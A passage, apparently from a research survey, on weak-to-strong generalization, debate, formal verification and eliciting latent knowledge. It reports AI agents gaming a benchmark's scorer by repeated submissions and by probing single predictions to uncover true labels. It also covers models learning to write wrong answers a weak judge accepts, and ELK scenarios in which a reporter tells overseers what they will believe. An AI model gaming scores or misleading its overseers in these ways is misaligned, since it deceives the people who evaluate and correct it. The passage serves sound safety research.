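Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the second setting. They gave a model easy questions with correct answers, tested it on hard questions, and compared it with a model that had learned from hard questions. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered*, is

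(accuracy after easy examples − accuracy after none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy after none).

A model might get 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones. The easy examples would then recover 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones, but the model would still get 42% of the hard questions wrong.

The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues ranked them by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments, they put eight or ten worked examples in the prompt of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every measure. To test whether the examples only showed the model how to lay out an answer, they also tried trivial examples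 in the same format. Accuracy depended on how hard the examples were, so the format did not fully explain the results.

Performance began to decline when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap when given eighth-grade examples and 57% when given third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues also found that easy labels can be better than hard ones if the hard ones contain more mistakes. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy set gave better results on hard college questions. Developers may sometimes do better by discarding unreliable labels past the boundary.

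In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) aimed to extend a model's ability to judge solutions, rather than its ability to write them, from easy problems to hard ones. Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so the ability to judge might extend further. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They first trained a reward model to score each step of a solution, using labels from levels 1 to 3 only, and then used its scores to train another model on problems from all five levels.

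The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test. The best earlier result from reinforcement learning, with supervision from every level, was 33.0%. But most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, which is about three more problems out of roughly 260.

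It's also unclear how much the reward model's scores on hard problems contributed. A version trained on easy problems alone, with a different algorithm, reached exactly the same accuracy on both groups. When Sun and colleagues added the hard problems to that version's training, its accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell from 16.0% to 10.7%.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem. It did better than a majority vote, especially on harder problems. Choosing among attempts also helped in programming. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts, a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on interview-level problems rose to 10.7%, from 3.3% with a single attempt. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three. These gains show transfer from easy problems to hard ones, but the reward model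 could only choose among answers that the other model had already produced.

### Ten bands of difficulty

Dividing questions into "easy" and "hard" can hide how quickly this transfer fades. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided each of six datasets into ten equal bands. They ranked the questions by how thousands of language models had answered them, using a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a right answer is

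1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and when ability is two units higher it is 88%.

They then fine-tuned a model on one band and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for every band and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped most on neighbouring bands. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of academic questions, training on the easiest band helped with other easy bands, but the benefit faded quickly and performance was poor on the harder half. On bands far from the training band, accuracy could fall below that of the same model before fine-tuning. On ARC, one of the datasets Hase and colleagues had used, almost nothing transferred in either direction. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models very little.

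Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are mostly not the ones that are hard for models. The highest correlation between a human measure of difficulty and their measure of difficulty for models was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, the correlation for answer length was −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. Most of the other correlations were close to zero.

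### Choosing among weak supervisors

Hard cases may also differ from easy ones in subject or style. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed in this way, the student often did worse than its weak supervisors. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while it trains the student. On unfamiliar data, it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% across tasks with images, text and human preferences. It also gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This comparison with other methods doesn't show how close RAVEN came to the results of training on true labels.

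Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for students that learn by linear methods such as ridge regression, no procedure can always choose the right weights from unlabelled data. In their example, each case is described by three coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns to predict 2u + z.

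Suppose the true value is u/2 + v. The supervisor's average squared error is then 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the supervisor's labels produced a student worse than the supervisor. If the true value is instead −(u/2 + v), the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the same training produced a student better than the supervisor. The cases, the supervisor's predictions and the student are identical under both assumptions. The example also includes a second supervisor, which is useful exactly when the first is not, and which of the two to use cannot be determined from the unlabelled data.

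Li and Cai show that a few correct labels can be enough to make the choice. The number required depends on how many supervisors there are and how different their teaching is, not on how complex the student is. But those labels must come from the same distribution as the cases in question, and no correct labels exist past the boundary.

### Filtering and rewriting weak labels

Developers can keep only the labels that a supervisor is likely to have got right, instead of choosing among supervisors. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a dataset with known answers to train a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations whether its label is correct. They then use the network to score the supervisor's labels on another dataset, and train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

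This worked well. In one test on multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student was right 65.1% of the time before training, 69.3% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 73.7% after training on the filtered ones, and 73.8% after training on true labels. In mathematics, the supervisor solved only 4.3% of the competition problems in the final test. The student improved from 10.9% to 22.0% with filtered labels and to 22.9% with true ones. In chess, some students trained on filtered labels did better than students trained on the official solutions.

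The multiple-choice test also shows how much these measures depend on their starting point. The supervisor was right 43.1% of the time, far less often than the untrained student. Under Burns and colleagues' formula, a student that learned nothing would have recovered 72% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, measure gains from the untrained student's score, so a student that learned nothing scores zero.

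The filter worked when the two datasets had different questions but the same answer format, such as when it moved from one set of multiple-choice questions to another or from one collection of mathematics problems to a harder one. In chess, the filter's training puzzles and the new ones came from the same source. The filter was less reliable when the format changed, as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also tended to select easier puzzles. In the running example, such a filter might keep mostly answers just past d = 0.8 and leave the student with few labels near d = 1.

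A third option is to *refine* the weak labels by showing the strong model some of them as examples and asking it to write better ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement can leave an error that more data will not remove. They assume that a strong model has several ways of answering, which they call concepts, and that it infers from the examples which one to use.

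Suppose it can answer carefully, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, or carelessly, which gives it 45% of the time. People want careful answers, but the weak examples contain mistakes, so the model infers this correctly only 90% of the time. The refined labels are then right

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%

of the time. Refining labels for a million more questions would not raise this to 95%. Statisticians say that a method like this is not *consistent*, meaning that it doesn't converge on the truth as the data grow. Somerstep and colleagues prove the same about training directly on the weak labels. They also describe a procedure that is consistent, but they warn that it is idealised and may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

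The proof concerns a simplified model of how language models work, and an inconsistent method can still be useful. Refining weak labels from 70% to 90% accuracy, for example, would be a large improvement. The remaining error matters most to developers who hope to remove it by collecting more weak labels.

### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents worked with a weak supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

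The best method in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in programming, because it relied on the student's initial judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method is related to inverting the noise rates but is more sophisticated. It estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary from case to case, and combines each weak label with the student's own leaning about which response is better. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models. With Sonnet 4 it improved accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance. The gain was small because the model's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen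 and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they asked only for a one-word choice and did not let it reason first.

The agents also exploited the scoring system. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some trained many copies of a model with different random settings and kept whichever scored best. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up to work out the true label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But even agents that did not exploit the scoring chose their methods by their test scores, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. The results on mathematics and programming are better evidence, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

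### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the optimistic results of 2024, but the studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things.

Hase and colleagues ranked questions by difficulty for people, and Kordi and colleagues by difficulty for models. The human ranking seems more relevant because human ability sets the boundary of the checkable region. But if the two rankings barely correlate, many questions that people find hard must be fairly easy for a model, and doing well on them may not require much generalization. Most models get the hardest questions in Kordi and colleagues' ranking wrong, so there may be little knowledge to draw out. Relying on the stronger model should work best on answers that are hard for people and easy for the model. The uncheckable region probably contains some answers like that and others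 that are hard for both.

The training also differed. Hase and colleagues mostly put a handful of examples in a prompt, and when they trained the model, they used only 160 questions and left most of its parameters unchanged. Kordi and colleagues retrained every parameter and went through the data five times. Burns and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuned models did worse on unfamiliar data than models that were only prompted. Some of the drop below the untrained model may therefore reflect damage from training rather than a lack of knowledge. Kordi and colleagues also began with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the models had less to learn from easy examples.

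The size of the gap in difficulty between training and test questions also matters. Most earlier comparisons used two or three levels of difficulty, so the training and test questions could be close together. Hase and colleagues found some decline over their largest gap, from third grade to college, which agrees with the later finding that transfer weakens with distance. Developers can't use these results to determine how far past the boundary they can go, because nobody knows how hard the questions with uncheckable answers are for the model. Kordi and colleagues' ranking can't measure that difficulty, since it depends on knowing which of the models' answers were right.

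### Which studies tested answers that no one could check

The researchers had true answers for the hard cases in every experiment, and usually used them for more than calculating the final score.

| Study | What made the test cases hard or unfamiliar | How true labels for such cases entered before the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A small model often got them wrong | The researchers compared methods against true labels many times, but held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks |
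| Hase and colleagues | People found them hard | They trained the comparison model |
| Sun and colleagues | They came from the top two levels of MATH | The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on problems from all five levels |
| Kordi and colleagues | Language models found them hard | They determined the difficulty ratings |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | They usually came from a different dataset with the same answer format | They trained the comparison model and, in one experiment, set the cut-off for the filter |
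| Wen and colleagues | A small model often got them wrong, and some came from other datasets | The agents could check their scores without limit |

*Alignment is not solved* lists weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can measure progress, thanks to PGR. That is true in experiments like these, but nobody can calculate PGR where trusted labels don't exist, because training the ceiling model and scoring the student both require true labels.

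Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort could produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific problems. Sun and colleagues compare their hard problems to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. But software can check a solution to an unsolved mathematical problem if it is written as a formal proof.

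The experiments are good evidence that strong models often contain knowledge missing from their labels, but much weaker evidence that a particular model can be trusted on a particular set of uncheckable answers, because the results varied so much with the task, the training method and the size of the gap. EleutherAI similarly concludes from its own mixed results that even if a model generalises as its developers hope, they need to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

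## Creating trusted labels for cases humans cannot check unaided

Better verification would remove the need to extrapolate. With trusted labels past d = 0.8, e(x) is no longer zero there, and the standard corrections work again without assumptions about the shape of a curve or the knowledge inside a model. Some researchers therefore try to extend what people can check. Software can check some proofs that no person could follow, forecasts can be compared with what later happened, and AI systems can help people judge work they could not judge alone.

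### What half the missing labels would be worth

If a new method provides trusted labels up to d = 0.9, 1,000 of the 2,000 uncheckable answers become checkable. A tenth of the pool is then unknown, and the range with no assumptions narrows from 20 percentage points to 10. Its position depends on the new labels. In world A, about 74% of the newly checked answers are right, so the share of right answers in the whole pool is between 0.754 and 0.854. In world B, none of them is right, and the range is 0.68 to 0.78. Ten random labels from the new region would almost certainly distinguish the two worlds, which no number of labels from below d = 0.8 could do.

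The new labels shrink the range by a larger factor if we assume that accuracy changes gradually. With L = 1, the range was 0.81 to 0.85. In world A, it shrinks to a quarter of that width, 0.821 to 0.831, because there are now half as many unknown answers and they are, on average, half as far from the boundary.

The benefit is smaller if the method works for only one kind of answer. Suppose half of the hard answers at every difficulty are mathematical proofs, which software can check, and the other half are business plans. Assuming that the plans are right as often as proofs of the same difficulty would be another extrapolation, because e(x) is still zero for every business plan.

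### Proofs that software can check

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture states that if the points of a smooth four-dimensional space can be matched with those of the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, continuously in both directions, then they can also be matched smoothly. The model constructed a counterexample, a space that has such a continuous matching but no smooth one.

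Few people could follow the model's whole proof, but, as with the Riemann hypothesis, they don't need to, because it is written in Lean and software can check it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a build report in which the checker accepted the proof, which used only Lean's standard axioms and had no gaps to take on trust. Once someone has written a formal proof, e(x) for that answer rises from zero to one.

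The checker verifies only the theorem it is given. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that OpenAI's papers give two proofs of the result, only one of which is in Lean. The other follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop. The papers also argue that infinitely many such spheres exist, but GeekRadar notes that this claim is outside the formal theorem, so specialists will have to check it in the usual way.

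Many results have no formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Estimating the reliability of the whole release from the 42% would assume that easily formalised results are as reliable as the rest.

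The lack of a formal proof does not show that an answer is wrong. Formal proofs of right answers therefore raise the lower bound on the share of right answers, while checks that can only refute answers reduce the upper bound. If Lean certified 600 of the 2,000 hard answers, the share for the pool would be at least 0.74 and still at most 0.88. Labeling a statement wrong requires a proof of its negation, as OpenAI's model produced for the Poincaré conjecture.

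### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. A correct version states that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivial, because x can equal y, but Lean would also accept a proof of it. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of the translations by a leading AI system changed the meaning.

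Some of these errors come from Lean's conventions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can change a statement's meaning without any visible mistake.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations that Lean can process also preserve the meaning. An AI agent translated 227 university-level statements. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also satisfied two language models that judged their meaning. The judges rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones. Newer models do much better. One judge accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.2.

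People therefore still have to read the statement, which is far easier than reading the proof. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page paper on the zeta function whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of that function. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counts about 328,000 lines in the Lean files for the Poincaré result. The auditors read the final statement and found that it denies a version of the conjecture adapted from Lean's standard library. As of 5 December, they had not yet reviewed all the intermediate definitions. Definitions that appear only inside the proof matter less, because Lean checks every step from them to the final statement.

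Most work has no formal statement to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows how to translate a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that a proof checker could settle. Proof assistants therefore leave e(x) at zero for such claims.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some of those claims have consequences that people can observe. Nobody can verify today that a new drug will pass its trial, but in three years the answer may be obvious. For such forecasts, e(x) is zero now and becomes positive later, though experiments can shorten the wait.

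Reddy M and Karmakar propose training AI models on outcomes instead of human judgements. In a small demonstration, they generated 2,048 candidate programs for each task and kept the one that a learned grader rated highest. On average, the chosen program gave the right output for 10% of the test inputs. When they instead ran the programs and kept the best performer, the average was 83%. When they trained a language model against a fixed grader, the model's scores rose while its real success rate fell by 90%. Retraining the grader on real results for about 10% of the answers kept the success rate six times as high as with the fixed grader.

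These outcomes arrived almost immediately because short programs run in moments. For slower outcomes, Reddy M and Karmakar suggest rewarding the AI based on the predictions of a second model, which developers would correct as results came in. Until a result arrives, the prediction is only a weak label. The second model would also learn mostly from claims that resolve quickly, so if slow claims are different, its predictions for them would be extrapolations.

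Even a known outcome may not settle whether the answer was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. After 100 such forecasts, the share that came true would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points.

Other cases never resolve. If a company follows a model's advice not to launch a product, nobody finds out how the product would have sold. When people act only on the options a model recommends, e(x) stays at zero for every option it rejects. They could fix this by trying a random sample of the rejected options, except where a mistake would be very harmful. Moral questions and many questions about historical causes have no later outcome that could settle them.

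A label can also arrive too late. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider plans to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. They point out that the decisive test is how the new system behaves after release. If the safety assessment was wrong, the evidence of the error could be a catastrophe. Researchers in other sciences can correct mistakes by repeated testing, although that can be slow. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it.

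### Splitting one hard judgement into easier ones

*Scalable oversight* includes any procedure that helps people judge work they could not judge unaided. It aims to produce a trustworthy judgement before the outcome is known. Many procedures use decomposition, which breaks a hard question into parts that people can check. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

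*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI writes the code, and a second AI objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't work as described, and the dispute then depends on which version of the library is installed. A human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

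Splitting can quickly reduce a huge question to a small one. Suppose one AI claims that a calculation with a million steps is correct. Its opponent says which half contains an error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has a single step to check. If people can check each possible final step, and the opponent can always find an error if there is one, then e(x) becomes positive for the whole calculation.

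However, the opponent may be unable to find the error. Suppose Alice, the first AI, falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob, the opponent, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. If exactly one range contains a factor and Bob guesses, he has a 99% chance of challenging a range where Alice is right. Researchers use the term *obfuscated argument* for an argument that both sides know contains an error neither can locate.

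In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability of each of Alice's subclaims instead of choosing a range. Here Bob gives each range a 99% chance of containing no factor, but gives a 0% chance to the claim that all 100 contain none. Alice must choose one range and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The reward depends on the size of Bob's error, which is only one percentage point on most ranges, so Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

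Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice cannot gain on average against a Bob with somewhat more computing power, and that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim can always win if the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with constant ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects correct arguments that have no stable version.

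The guarantees become weak for large arguments. The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can use only a few per step. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice also shrinks with every round. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, it is about one four-millionth of the largest reward in the final round, so it could be hard to detect in training. The proof also assumes the human judgement at the end is correct.

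### How well debate works in practice

Debates help people judge more accurately, but their verdicts are still often wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, and gave about half of these judges a false belief about the subject beforehand. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges improved from 41.3% accuracy to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. Small groups that read a debate and combined their answers by weighted voting reached 65.3%, so about a third of their labels were wrong.

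Results with AI judges are mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker model judged. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed how often it rejected right ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. In the other two pairs, neither was true, and debate had no effect.

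*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate at Google DeepMind to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. This stability matters because, as in weak-to-strong training, stopping at the peak requires true answers to find it. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the judge favoured length, and longer critiques won almost every debate.

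A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which a guard tries to catch or control an opponent. They used the results to estimate how often the guard would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a gap that gives the stronger player in chess about a 91% chance of winning. Even with intermediate models to supervise the opponent in stages, the guard's estimated success rate was 9% to 14% in three of the games. In debate it was 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time. All the rates were lower against even stronger opponents.

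Decomposition can also produce subtasks that miss the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

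### When a verdict counts as a trusted label

Debate can produce a verdict on every hard answer, but a verdict is a trusted label only if people know how often such verdicts are wrong on answers that hard. The noise equation shows why. Suppose a debate protocol accepts 70% of the 2,000 hard answers. On test cases with known answers, it accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If those rates also hold past the boundary, the share of right answers there is

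(0.70 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 71%.

The share is 55% if the protocol accepts 40% of wrong answers past the boundary, but it could be zero if the protocol accepts 70%. Using the protocol therefore replaces the graders' unknown error rates with its own, which are also unknown.

Experiments usually measure these rates on cases with known answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the final answers and see when the judge was fooled. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their result would extend to tasks that software cannot check. On hard cases where people need debate, e(x) stays at zero until someone has good grounds for trusting the verdicts.

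Debate could still narrow the range if its error rates depend less on difficulty than human graders' do. As with panels of models, limits on those rates are enough. If the protocol accepts at least 90% of right answers and at most 20% of wrong ones past the boundary, the share for the whole pool is between 0.805 and 0.836. The limit on wrong answers is harder to defend, because AI debaters may get better at misleading the judge as questions get more difficult.

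### Subtasks that need judgement, and errors that coincide

Bowkis and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that some subtasks still need fallible judgement. For example, a safety assessment might include judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts disagree about questions like this, and splitting such a question further may not produce smaller ones whose answers a person can simply look up.

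Bowkis and colleagues also reply that decomposition is useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. Even easier subtasks may not be enough. Suppose people judge a whole argument correctly 60% of the time, and each of its ten parts correctly 95% of the time. If they have to get every part right and their errors are independent, they succeed 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time, which is no better than judging the argument whole. Debate has an advantage because the judge rules on only one disputed part and could be right 95% of the time, but this again requires the debaters to find the part that matters.

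The second objection is that uncertainties are often correlated, which makes the parts hard to recombine. Suppose ten studies each conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be 5% or more. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols handle this poorly because most assume the parts are easy to combine.

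Prover-estimator debate handles part of the problem. Bob's estimates can include connections between subclaims, and a stable argument has to hold up even if errors coincide. But for the ten studies, this guarantees only that the chance of all being wrong is at most 20%, the same limit as for one study. To justify a lower figure, someone would have to show how independent the studies' errors are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. People could check these more easily, and there would be fewer connections to account for.

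## Does the model learn the truth or the human's judgement?

Even with proof checkers and debate, people will be unable to check some answers, and developers may have to rely on a trained model's verdicts about them. The reliability of those verdicts depends on whether the model learned to accept answers that are right or answers that a human would conclude are right. Every correct label fits both rules, which differ only where people make mistakes.

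In the running example, human graders accept 1,600 of the 2,000 answers past d = 0.8. A model that had learned to predict human verdicts would accept the same 1,600 in both world A and world B. A model that could recognise right answers and had learned to report them would accept 1,450 in world A and none in world B.

The easy-to-hard experiments don't show whether models learn to predict the truth or human judgement, because experts knew the answers to the hard questions. A model that predicted what a competent expert would say could have scored as well as one that predicted the truth.

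### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

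A video can look good even though the diamond is gone, because some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera to keep showing an untouched room. The predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not predict the misleading picture. People watching the video can't access that information, so it is *latent*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report it.

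The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the *reporter*, that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

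Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in the building, the translator looks for the diamond among those positions. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

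The two reporters give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. Any mistakes in the labels would give the simulator the lower loss, because it reproduces them.

### Collecting labels that a human simulator would get wrong

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it would fail. The builder first tries to find better training data.

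Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. People could think of perhaps a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and decides that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong and a direct translator gets it right, so training on the operator's label favours honest reporting.

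The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would also match the operator's labels, but it would fail later, when the AI exploited something no human knows about, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

The builder then gives people AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, to help them discover what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that training a neural network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. The reporter could therefore simulate the best-informed person the developers' budget can produce and still miss tampering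 that relies on knowledge that person lacks.

This limits what new trusted labels can achieve. If debate extended reliable labels to d = 0.9, a model that simulated an unaided human would start to make visible mistakes, and training could correct them. A model that simulated a human with access to debate would not make visible mistakes until reliable labels extended beyond d = 0.9.

A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. But this picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people could not use it to label anything they care about.

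### Penalising the human simulator

If both reporters fit the labels equally well, developers can use *regularization*, which adds a penalty on some other property to the training loss. Training should then favour the reporter with the lower penalty.

One option is to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. But translation gets harder as the predictor becomes more elaborate. Suppose simulating a person takes 1,000 units of code for any predictor, while translation takes 100 units for a simple predictor and 5,000 for one that describes the room atom by atom. The penalty would then favour the translator for the simple predictor and the simulator for the more powerful one.

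Penalising computation time looks better, because a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to reason again using the human's picture of the world. The breaker's counterexample is that this reasoning might be easy in all the training cases, so simulation would take little time. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether choosing the cases cleverly would fix this.

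*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses penalising a reporter that waits for the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The penalty might fail if a robber first tampers with the camera so well that no one will ever notice, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. People's belief that the diamond is safe is then settled before the diamond's fate, so a reporter can answer sooner by reporting what people will believe than by waiting to find out what happens to the diamond.

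Another penalty applies to answers that are inconsistent across many related situations. A dishonest reporter would then have to make its answers consistent, which might take more work than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could do this with little work, but say that their argument is "very far from watertight".

A counterexample in this game only has to be possible, so the failure of these remedies doesn't show that honest reporting is unlikely, or how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues call it "prima facie plausible" that training on easy questions would be enough, because the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate what the predictor has already computed. They look for a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one that only tends to work could fail with little warning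 soon after models surpass people. Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at perhaps 50%.

### The impossibility theorems of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the informal argument into theorems. The paper represents a training environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of which variables affect which others, with separate nodes for the AI agent's answers and its reward. An evaluator, either a person or a program, rewards answers that match its own best guess.

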